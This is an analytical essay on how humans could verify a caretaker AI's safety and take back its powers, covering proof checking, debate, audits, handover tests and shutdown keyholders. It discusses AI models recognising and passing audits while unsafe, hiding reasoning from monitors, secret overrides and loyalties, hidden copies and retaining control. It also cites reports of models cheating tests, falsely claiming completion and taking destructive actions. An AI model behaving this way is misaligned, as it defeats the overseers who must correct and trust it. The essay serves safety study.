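When a computer accepts a proof written in Lean, it has checked only that version, which may differ from the one people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) and neither factor can then be negative. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a false proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which gives −1 rather than 1 when *x* is 0. The chatbot used the correct factors without flagging the change, and Lean accepted the translation. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it would have thought the false proof was right.

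Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one place, the paper claims a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. The researchers conclude that the code establishes the theorem but doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct, though they don't claim it is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* calls the problem unlikely to be fatal, and says OpenAI thinks its models may have found two separate proofs.

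The mismatch hardly matters to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It would matter to the caretaker's panel if its members relied on the written argument to conclude that the design would work outside the conditions the theorem covers.

The formal statement can also be wrong. Google DeepMind asks contributors to *Formal Conjectures*, its library of unsolved problems written in Lean, to correct entries that don't match the original problems. Experts have usually studied these problems for years and can spot a bad translation, but there is no agreed definition of a safe AI to check a translation against.

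If the researchers proved that their AI would never disobey its operators, the theorem could still hold for an AI that stopped the operators from giving unwelcome orders, or for one that did nothing except shut down when told to. The researchers could add conditions to exclude such cases, but they would have to think of each one, and checking the proof by computer would not reveal which they had missed.

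Formal proof would still help the panel a great deal. A computer could check a thousand pages of argument while the members checked the statement being proved, the definitions and the assumptions. Those might fill only a few pages, although a definition of "harm" or "control" that worked for a superintelligent AI could be long.

### Letting AIs argue in front of a judge

Researchers have proposed *debate* for questions that nobody can state as a theorem. One AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who has won. Suppose an argument for the solution has 1,000 steps, too many for the judge to check. If one of them is false, the attacker can point to it, and the judge only has to examine that step. This gives the defender a reason to avoid false steps.

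Debate is a form of *scalable oversight*, which aims to help people supervise AIs whose work they could not judge unaided. It usually works by breaking a hard question into smaller, easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues see two unsolved problems with using it to judge whether an AI is safe. First, experts will still disagree about some of the smaller questions that require judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a weak AI apply to a strong one. Second, the evidence for safety is not a single chain of deductions in which a failure can be traced to one step.

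Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new AI is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Each paper has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and the AI is safe if at least one is right. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, and that theory has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 20 per cent. An attacker in the debate could not win by pointing to one bad paper, because each might be sound if the theory were true. It would have to persuade the judge that the papers were less independent than they looked, which is a question with no clear-cut answer.

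OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts are a small-scale example of this. One sign error invalidated three results, and people could trace the dependence. But Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the dependence between AI-made papers to be unknown, because the AIs share weights and training data. They suggest testing oversight methods by having one team instruct an AI to hide errors in a body of research while another team tries to find them with AI help.

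### Which judge to use

Human judges working alone would be slow and inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. If one vote of such a panel decided the caretaker's release, the outcome would depend considerably on who was on the panel.

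The caretaker would have more time and knowledge, but its verdict would decide its own future. The governments could ask a different AI with no stake in whether the caretaker stayed, but they would still need to know that this AI was honest about its own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. An AI asked for a verdict on an equally impossible question might also give a confident answer.

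People helped by AI have the best chance of the three, because they can use an AI to find possible flaws and then check those flaws themselves. Bastounis and colleagues worked this way on one passage of the Navier–Stokes proof. They told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, and in under four minutes it identified the extra derivative and the lines of code where it occurred, which they could then confirm. The method works only if people can understand a flaw once it is pointed out, and a solution may still have flaws even if the AI finds none.

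The panel would also have to get its AI helpers from a source other than the caretaker, or audit them as thoroughly as it audits the caretaker. After thirty years of the caretaker deciding which AI projects could go ahead, there might be no independent AI capable enough to help. The governments would have to plan for this at the start, for instance by keeping a separate group of researchers and systems that the caretaker could inspect but not alter.

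Finally, the panel would have to decide how long its review could take. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of part of another famous problem, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory. According to Hindustan Times, the proof runs to 1,147 pages, and a committee of five physicists is keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct. Physicists can go on using the theory while they wait. But if the caretaker's panel took the same approach, the caretaker would stay in power until the panel was convinced, and nobody outside the panel could tell whether its doubts were reasonable.

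## How would anyone know that the AI has really let go?

Suppose the panel accepts the researchers' solution, and the caretaker announces that it has given up control. It stops sending orders, and the governments sign a document taking back its powers. All this would look the same if the caretaker had left a copy of itself running somewhere, or if the officials didn't yet know that they couldn't manage without it.

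### What has to be true afterwards

A handover is complete when:

- no copy or successor of the caretaker still acts on its behalf;
- people can run everything that it ran;
- its earlier choices do not dictate theirs;
- any AI that replaces it is itself safe.

To rule out hidden copies, inspectors would have to find every computer that could run one. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a plan for the US and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by tracking AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, most of which sit in data centres too large to hide. The other 1.5 per cent might still be enough to run a caretaker. If it had been using a tenth of the world's AI chips, the untraced chips could run about 15 per cent of its copies.

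Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, discusses it in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The interview's summary says that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects. But a hidden copy of the caretaker would have less catching up to do, since it would start with all the caretaker's abilities. Inspectors would also rely partly on chip makers' customer records, which the caretaker could have altered during thirty years of policing the chip trade.

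A copy might also run on someone else's computers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that its model GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A caretaker would presumably be better at this. Inspectors who found a successor might not recognise it, because it could have different weights and an ordinary job, such as scheduling ships, and they couldn't tell its goals from its weights.

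Until the caretaker is gone, officials can't tell whether people can run what it ran. Trained staff may seem to run a control room well only because the caretaker has been quietly correcting their mistakes. After thirty years, most of the engineers who had run a power grid without the caretaker would have retired.

The caretaker's past choices will always have some influence, because every government inherits decisions from the one before. The test is whether people can reverse those choices without too much difficulty. If the caretaker had designed all the world's chip factories so that only its own software could operate them, officials would be formally free to change this, but the change might take 20 years. Its influence on the officials would be harder to detect. They may agree with its policies because the policies are good, or because it helped decide what they learned at school,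 and asking them wouldn't show which reason was the real one.

### What an audit can show

If a new AI takes over some of the caretaker's work, people would probably judge its safety by an audit, in which examiners put it in situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Suppose they start out thinking that the new AI is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that 95 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of unsafe ones pass the audit. Out of 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, 95 and 20 would pass. An AI that passes is therefore safe with a probability of 95/115, or about 83 per cent. After three independent passes, the probability is

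0.95³ / (0.95³ + 0.20³) ≈ 0.857 / (0.857 + 0.008) ≈ 99%

Now suppose that an unsafe AI recognises audits and behaves well in all of them. After three passes, the examiners would be only 46 per cent sure that the AI is safe, slightly less than at the start. Their confidence falls because a safe AI sometimes fails an audit by accident, while this unsafe one never does.

The next table shows what happens if only some unsafe systems can do this.

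| Share of unsafe systems that recognise every audit | Probability of safety after one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 77% | 89% |
| 50% | 61% | 63% |
| All | 49% | 46% |

If the share were 10 per cent, further audits would never raise the probability above 89 per cent. After a few rounds, nearly all the unsafe systems still passing can recognise audits, and another audit of the same kind can't catch them.

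The figure of 99 per cent also holds only if the audits are independent, as repeated tests of the solution must be. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay about Anthropic's published tests of one of its models, points out that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they evaluated. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions.

### Models that recognise tests

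Current models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to classify 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured how often each model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The weakest models scored about 76 per cent and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families they compared.

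Some of the clues had little to do with testing. In a separate experiment with real conversations, every model tended to rate those produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. Which model produced a conversation accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues developed a correction for this because it could otherwise change which models seemed most aware.

Their study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked directly. A model in the middle of a job might never consider whether the job was real, though some models do so unprompted. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in Apollo's tests for scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of a model's own goals. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025)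 adds that this model often correctly identified the purpose of an alignment test. For the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the course of training.

There is evidence that recognising a test affects how a model behaves. Several groups that Li and colleagues cite located the internal activity that accompanies this recognition. When they strengthened or suppressed it, the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. Examiners might therefore improve audits by suppressing the recognition and checking whether the AI behaves worse. They would need access to the model's internals, and they could suppress only the activity they had found.

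### Looking past the behaviour

Examiners can also study what happens inside a model, which researchers call interpretability, or read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Either method could reveal something hidden behind good behaviour.

Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that it was crossing a line. Nobody could have learned this from the actions alone, because they might have been honest mistakes. Anthropic also reported that the model reasoned about tests and grading at significant rates, sometimes without putting this into words.

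This is real progress, but the examiners had already seen the bad actions and knew where to look. A caretaker that planned to return to power in ten years might not have done anything bad yet for them to start from.

Different methods can also give conflicting results for the same model. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's test results, says Anthropic found that the model talked about being tested more than its recent predecessors had. Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave the opposite result, and Anthropic was confident that Petri was wrong. Anthropic may well have been right, but examiners deciding whether to trust a successor would also have to choose between two instruments, with more at stake. When Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties, that was one more pass in the calculation above. The value of such a pass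 depends on what the model would have done if it had thought nobody was testing it.

Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the easier checks, but it is becoming less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in what it calls monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI tested this in ordinary conditions and in conditions that gave the model an incentive to evade its monitors.

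The finding means that a monitor reading Astra's reasoning is more likely to miss misbehaviour than with earlier models, not that Astra misbehaves more often. If the trend continues, examiners would also lose the simplest way to notice that an AI has recognised their audit, which is reading its remark that this looks like a test.

### Handing over to AIs that people trust

Several researchers have planned in some detail how humans could hand over control to AI successors. Although these plans start with humans in control rather than a caretaker AI, they still have to establish that the successor is safe, as any handover to an AI would.

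Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes how people could let AIs do nearly all the work of building better-aligned successors, managing outside dangers and choosing a strategy. It recommends starting with AIs only slightly more capable than this work requires, because more capable ones would be harder to align. If the first AIs were good enough, even if imperfect, each generation would make the next one wiser and more reliable, and early mistakes would shrink over time. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, a commitment to leave never came back once it was lost. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this self-correction exists, but unsure how it works or how good the first AIs would have to be.

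Most of the evidence would come from watching what the AIs do:

- People could give an AI an early-stage problem from a field that they have since worked out, such as string theory, and see whether it makes sound progress. They would have to keep later results out of its training.
- They could ask it to reproduce research that its authors never published.
- They could offer it an easy chance to gain something by cheating.
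- They could train versions of the AI under weaker supervision and measure how much worse each behaves on tasks its supervisors couldn't check. From this they would estimate how the real AI behaves on tasks that nobody can check.

The last of these is the most interesting for a handover because it addresses work that humans can't judge, but it depends on the trend continuing well beyond the available data. Redwood doesn't expect the tests to provide high levels of assurance, and says they would be a mess if developers had only a few months to run them.

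The plan also mostly assumes that people have already ruled out scheming, and that the AI doesn't behave differently because it knows it is being tested. The evidence on test recognition puts both assumptions in doubt. The tests could show that a well-meaning AI had poor judgement, but people couldn't rely on them to expose an AI that was behaving well only until the tests ended.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood has also sketched how to gain time for building AIs that people could defer to. People would keep AIs as capable as top human experts under tight control, then rule out serious misalignment, and only later trust them with everything. He imagined having five to ten years before anyone had to build vastly smarter systems, with more than three of those years left for the trusted AIs to decide what to do next. He would want evidence that the AIs were not conspiring against their testers, that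 they behaved well in ordinary cases, and that they could handle difficult philosophical questions whose answers people had a good way to check. He admits that he has no amazing proposals for aligning them, beyond a huge amount of research.

Under *AI 2040*, the world would pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs outperform top human experts, and could extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Kokotajlo describes evidence that would come in stages. Independently trained AIs would first monitor one another while teams of people tried to defeat the safeguards. Developers would use interpretability and better training to produce expert-level AIs that were honest and cooperative. Those AIs would then do the research needed to build systems that people could understand thoroughly or prove safe.

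Kokotajlo favours a long pause because some failures stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could hide its misalignment for as long as it needed to. More time helps only if researchers use it to find better methods, since repeating a test the AI can recognise would add little.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, people hand control to the AIs only in the scenario's epilogue, once they are certain that the AIs are fully aligned. None of the audits in the table could give anyone that certainty. Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, so its agreement with his other work is not independent support for either.

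These plans end with AIs in charge of most of the work rather than returning it to people. Redwood does want people to keep control of long-term questions, such as how to govern the Earth. Its AIs would accept correction and shutdown through an official channel, and would keep influence and resources "to hand back to the humans". They would also keep checking whether the arrangement was going well and bring people back in if that seemed better.

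But the AIs would make that judgement themselves. Redwood adds that if the AIs had become better than people at managing the situation, and nobody could slow AI development, it would be better to let them repair a problem than to halt, even if things were going wrong. That may be correct, but it would be a reason to delay returning control just when people most wanted it back. If a caretaker yielded to a successor of this kind, its own term would end, but people would have the same questions about the successor.

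### Trial periods

Governments could take the caretaker's powers back one at a time. They might run the power grid themselves for a year while the caretaker continued to guard against dangerous AI projects, and then take over the ports. Each trial would show whether the staff could do the daily work and whether the instructions were complete. It could also uncover systems nobody had listed, because something would stop working when engineers disconnected the caretaker.

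Rare emergencies are harder to cover in a trial. If the chance of a serious crisis is 5 per cent a year, a three-year trial has an 86 per cent chance of containing none. Drills could help, but people can rehearse only the crises they have thought of. The caretaker would also have to be unable to step in during a drill.

A successor would be hard to test in a trial because AIs could work so fast. Redwood suggests a trial about a fifth as long as the time people would then rely on the AIs. At 50 times human speed, an AI would do more than eight years of work in a two-month trial, and thousands of copies might be working at once. Redwood considers checking that work the main difficulty, because in some fields it could take people years. A trial also couldn't safely include the most dangerous tasks, such as training a more powerful AI.

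A trial period shows even less about what an AI intends. If the AI can undo each stage of the handover, it loses nothing by cooperating, so its good conduct is weak evidence that it will let go. For example, it could return nine of its ten powers but keep control of the world's communications, which it could use to take back the other nine. Officials would have learned almost nothing about whether it would give up the last power.

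People would do better to start by taking back the powers that would let the caretaker retake the rest, such as its robots and its access to other people's computers. If it resisted, they would at least find out before they had disbanded any independent defences. But the caretaker probably uses those same powers to block dangerous projects, so people would have to be ready to take over its hardest job at the beginning of the handover, when they had the least practice.

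Some officials might want the caretaker to stay in the background and step in only if people made a terrible mistake. But as long as it could take back control on its own judgement, it would not have given up control, even if it left every decision to people for fifty years. People could make only the decisions it was willing to accept, and they might not know where the limit was until they reached it.

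A handover that *people* can reverse does not have this defect. *AI 2040* includes such arrangements for the treaty itself, with governments, not the AIs, holding the means to reverse it. If the agreement broke down, any computing power countries had added since signing would be destroyed. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the US could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could more easily act against them.

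For a caretaker, the equivalent would be a stored copy that couldn't run until people brought it out. The copy would protect people if the handover went badly, and it would make them less afraid to start a trial. But a faction could steal it or switch it on without permission, so the inspectors who had searched the world for hidden copies would have to guard this one indefinitely.

### Whether people could still govern

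Even if an AI honestly gave up every power, people might be left unable to use those powers. Conitzer's worry about people coming to depend on an AI applies to skills and may also apply to whole institutions.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it. Governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI does more of this work, these institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them, so elections could continue but have less and less effect. These changes can reinforce each other, for instance when a company that has replaced its staff with AI spends the savings on lobbying for laws that favour companies like itself.

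If this is right, a legislature might take back its powers from the caretaker but have little to govern with. Its revenue would come from automated companies and its information from AI systems, and its citizens could no longer press their demands by going on strike. Kokotajlo similarly fears that governments will have less incentive to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

One reply is that people can depend on something without being ruled by it. Patients rely on doctors whose work they couldn't do, but they still control their treatment because they can get a second opinion or go elsewhere. *AI 2040* aims to preserve that kind of choice in a world where only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs. Many companies in several countries would offer comparable AIs and publish how they trained them, and every citizen would receive a share of the proceeds. Kokotajlo also expects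 people with very fast AI assistants to adapt more quickly than they could alone.

The competing companies are the more convincing part of this reply. A dividend would keep people out of poverty, but it wouldn't give the government a new reason to need them, and a later government could cut it. A choice of advisers gives people some protection as long as the advisers don't all share the same faults and somebody can still recognise bad advice. After thirty years under a single caretaker, people might not have that choice.

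Skills are easier to protect than bargaining power. Airlines make pilots practise landing without the autopilot, and governments could require staff to do parts of the caretaker's work themselves for several weeks each year. The work would be less efficient and the world less well guarded during those weeks, but officials would have a record of what people could do without the caretaker. The practice would have to begin in the caretaker's first year, while some people still remembered how to do the work.

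## Who should hold the power to shut down or release the AI?

Whoever can shut the caretaker down has power over everyone who depends on it. Suppose one official holds the off switch and threatens to use it unless other countries give hers better trade terms. Their governments think there is only a 5 per cent chance that she means it. But if losing the caretaker would do them 1,000 units of harm and giving in would do 20, the expected harm from refusing is 50, so they give in. She gets the terms without using the switch, and she can make another demand next year.

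A person who can shut down the caretaker AI could also threaten to do so. An AI that expects to do better by staying on has a reason to obey her, so she might govern the world through it. An AI indifferent to being stopped would ignore the threat, but the governments couldn't.

If nobody can shut down or release the caretaker AI, nobody can use that power to blackmail the world, but a mistake in the AI's goals becomes permanent. Nobody would be able to shut down or release Goertzel's nanny AI for 200 years.

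Designers can reduce the incentive to seize the switch by making it do as little as possible. A switch that only stops the caretaker is less useful to a would-be ruler than a password that makes the caretaker obey. Designers can also separate the power to stop the caretaker in an emergency from the power to release it, which means ending its term because the solution is ready. People may have to decide on an emergency stop within minutes, but they can debate a release for months.

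### The people who build it

The developers will know the system best, but they will also have had the chance to tamper with it. One of Goertzel's critics worried that the developers would secretly add an override that made the nanny obey only them. Goertzel replies that this would be dangerous for them, because anyone who suspected an override might capture and torture them for the password. But developers who had an override could use the nanny's robots to protect themselves. Honest developers would be in more danger, since they couldn't prove they had no password.

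Goertzel's better answer is to develop the nanny through an open, international and democratic process, so that no small group could easily add something to it in secret. Whether that can happen depends on how the nanny comes to power. He says that either the most powerful governments would cooperate, or one party would install it without asking anyone else's permission. He finds both conceivable, but only the first is compatible with an open, democratic process.

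Openness also helps less with today's AI systems than with the kind Goertzel expected, because nobody can find an override by reading a model's weights the way thousands of people could by reading a program. Perez cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a secret password. A hidden loyalty might work the same way and stay invisible in every audit that lacked the password. Outsiders would therefore have to watch the training, including the data and everyone with access to it.

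In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought conclude that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over an established democracy. Anyone who wants to seize a government has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt may fail if enough of them refuse. Leaders could remove that obstacle by replacing these people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Developers could also give military AI a secret loyalty that security tests don't detect, or a few insiders could keep others from using the AI systems that are best at strategy and hacking.

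A caretaker AI would make it much easier for plotters to seize power, because it would already have worldwide surveillance and the means to enforce its decisions. If they controlled it, they would hardly need a coup. But they would depend on the AI staying loyal to them, and people would have installed a caretaker because nobody yet knew how to make an advanced AI reliably loyal to anyone. A secret override might work for a while and then fail, leaving nobody in control.

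### One trusted person

Yudkowsky suggested a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the outcome the AI predicted and answer only yes or no before the AI started running irrevocably. The judge would have far less power than a developer with a password, because she couldn't change the plan to benefit herself.

That protection weakens if she judges more than once. If the programmers bring her a new plan each time she refuses, she can hold out for the one that suits her best. With ten plans, she is effectively choosing one of the ten, and the programmers will start designing plans she will like.

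Yudkowsky was unsure whether anyone should have this veto. He asked whether people in the past should be able to veto the future, and imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led there. He was certain that something about a good future would horrify people today. A Last Judge might therefore reject an excellent outcome because it was strange to her.

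Yudkowsky also gave an example of what the Last Judge might have to decide. The AI predicts a world in which infants grow into nonhuman minds because their own wishes lead them there. The judge sees weeping parents and reads sophisticated moral arguments for letting it happen. Yudkowsky didn't expect this outcome, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get ten correct answers. He left open whether a Last Judge was necessary and warned that one would be hard to set up safely.

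The Last Judge acts before the AI starts, so she can prevent a bad launch but can't end a caretaker's term thirty years later. The governments could appoint another judge to approve the handover, but she would need a prediction of what would happen afterwards, and the caretaker would probably be the only system able to make one. It could control her decision by choosing what to show her.

### An idealised judge

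The designers might try to get round the judge's limitations by having the AI calculate what she would decide if she knew more and thought more clearly. This idealised version of her would then hold the veto. Thomas Cederborg, in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, argues that people could not rely on this veto to protect them if they gave an AI a disastrous goal.

The veto might malfunction. If the designers launched the AI only because they trusted the veto, it would have helped cause the disaster that followed. Reckless people might also remove the veto because they were convinced that their goal for the AI was right. Careful people might remove it too. If the veto blocked the launch five times in a row while a rival team prepared to launch something worse, the designers could reasonably conclude that it was broken, switch it off and go ahead, even though it had been right every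 time.

Cederborg's other main objection is that the idealised judge may not be the person the designers had in mind. A person can be idealised in many ways, and no amount of intelligence reveals which is correct. In his example, the designers want to idealise a man called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is. They produce a mind that resembles Steve in some ways and knows that it isn't human. This mind feels uncomfortable interfering in anything humans have begun, so it approves a plan that it can see is based on a misunderstanding. Neither Steve nor the AI objects, because Steve shares the misunderstanding and the AI's goal comes from the same set of definitions.

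The story is far-fetched, but it illustrates a more ordinary danger. The people who define the judge will often be the people who define the AI's goal, and one false assumption could ruin both. The veto would then fail just when people needed it. Cederborg compares the veto to a seat belt, which is worth wearing but dangerous for a driver who believes it makes crashes harmless.

In an online discussion in 2010, Yudkowsky said that he had also been inclined to give a veto to an idealised group of donors to the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), where he worked. Each donor's weight would depend on the share of their income they had given, or on some other measure of effort. Someone who gave 20 per cent of a small salary would count for more than a billionaire who gave 1 per cent. The group could use its veto only once and would have no detailed control.

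Another participant pointed out that donors could increase their influence by lowering their incomes. It's also hard to see why people who had paid for an AI project should speak for the billions who hadn't, although a veto gives them less power to abuse than a vote on the details would. Yudkowsky himself noted that the rest of the process would have to change so that it didn't deliberately aim to barely avoid the veto. Any judge faces this problem, because an AI that searches millions of plans for one that will pass may find the worst plan the judge would accept.

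### Five keys

Several people could share the switch, so that no single person could blackmail the world or be the only one to fail. Suppose five people hold keys, and any three of them can shut the caretaker down. When they ought to stop it, each has a 10 per cent chance of failing to act. The group fails if at least three of them fail. If their failures are independent, the probability of this is

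10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent. The same calculation applies to the opposite mistake. If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of turning the key when the caretaker should keep running, the group wrongly stops it about 0.9 per cent of the time.

Requiring fewer or more keys makes one mistake rarer and the other more common.

| Keys needed | The group fails to stop it when it should | The group stops it when it shouldn't |
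|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

The number of keys required also determines how many people it takes to abuse the switch. With five keyholders, if two keys are enough, any two holders can threaten to shut the caretaker down. If four are required, any two can keep it in power by refusing to act. If three are required, either kind of abuse takes three conspirators.

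These figures hold only if the holders act independently. If three of them belong to the same alliance and always act together, the other two make no difference, and the group fails 10 per cent of the time, the same as a single person. If the caretaker persuades two holders that it should stay, the remaining three must all turn their keys, and they have a 27 per cent chance of failing.

All five holders might also rely on the same information. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a false report convinces all of them that nothing is wrong, the group's overall chance of failure rises to 5.8 per cent. Having nine holders, any five of whom could act, would lower this only to 5.1 per cent, because the extra holders would read the same report.

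A group can even be less reliable than its individual members. If each holder had a 60 per cent chance of failing to act after thirty comfortable years, the group of five would fail 68 per cent of the time.

Keyholders may also wait for one another to act. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The danger was plain, and anyone was allowed to press the button. A keyholder who suspected a caretaker of wrongdoing would have much weaker evidence than those riders had, and much more to lose by being wrong.

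The caretaker would also need to know that an order really came from the keyholders. In a case Perez cites, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

Governments could choose key holders from rival countries, give them separate sources of information and keep the caretaker from contacting them privately. Rivals are less likely to conspire, but they might turn their keys, or refuse to, for reasons unrelated to whether the caretaker is safe. A country whose AI project the caretaker is blocking would gain from a shutdown, while one that has done well under the caretaker would lose.

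### A condition instead of a person

An automatic shutdown would leave nobody to bribe, persuade or threaten. The caretaker might stop on a certain date, or when an instrument detected that it was using more computing power than allowed. A machine could also react faster than people. In the 2010 discussion, somebody compared a powerful AI to a self-steering car travelling at 250 miles an hour, and said that whether or not you trust the steering, you wouldn't let a human take the wheel at that speed.

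People would still have to write the condition and maintain the instrument, and whoever did so could cheat. People would also decide what happened next. For example, Conitzer's scheme for shutdown-seeking AI guarantees safety only if developers stop building stronger systems once one has switched itself off.

A sudden stop may be dangerous. Perez contrasts the escalator with a chemical plant, where cutting everything off at once can release the chemicals that the operators want to contain. Trained staff have to shut the plant down in a set order. A caretaker that ran power grids and guarded against dangerous AI would be much more like the plant, so an automatic trigger would have to start an orderly handover rather than just cut the power. But the trigger would go off even if the replacement staff weren't ready.

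An automatic condition is therefore most useful for limiting the people who hold the keys, by setting a term that expires unless they renew it.

### Who can stop AI now

In June 2026, the US government took two of the most capable AI models out of use. Perez reports that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, and had given Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

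The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

The stop was fast and effective, but the government had to use export controls to get it, and never published the order or its legal basis. Perez finds no American law specific to AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request that summer, it did so under voluntary agreements. Both companies complied, but a caretaker might not, and officials would have had no practice at forcing it to stop.

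The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar, and that organisations using such systems suspend them when they have reason to suspect a serious risk. But according to Perez, the Act doesn't settle who may order a suspension, what evidence they need, or when the system may restart. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses. These powers give the Commission leverage over models on the European market, but not over one that a company runs privately elsewhere.

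Perez examined forty laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation could resume.

He also had two language models from different companies classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. The figure may be too high for AI in general, because people are less likely to report an incident that somebody stopped early. The reasons nobody intervened are more informative. Where AI had spread false information or caused economic harm, someone could usually have intervened but lacked clear authority. Where it had caused physical harm or acted as an agent, the technical means to stop it were mostly missing. A caretaker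 would act on the physical world through many agents, so a law naming its keyholders wouldn't be enough without the technical means to stop it.

### Companies that stop themselves

For now, the decision to hold back a leading AI model most often falls to the executives of the company that made it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off the main training of its next model until at least January.

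Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the risks of AI depend partly on whether developers "are willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. At present, holding back is mostly voluntary. KTVU quotes him as calling a complete stop or pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

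Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model to help build the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading developer wait, because a company that waits alone may lose its lead.

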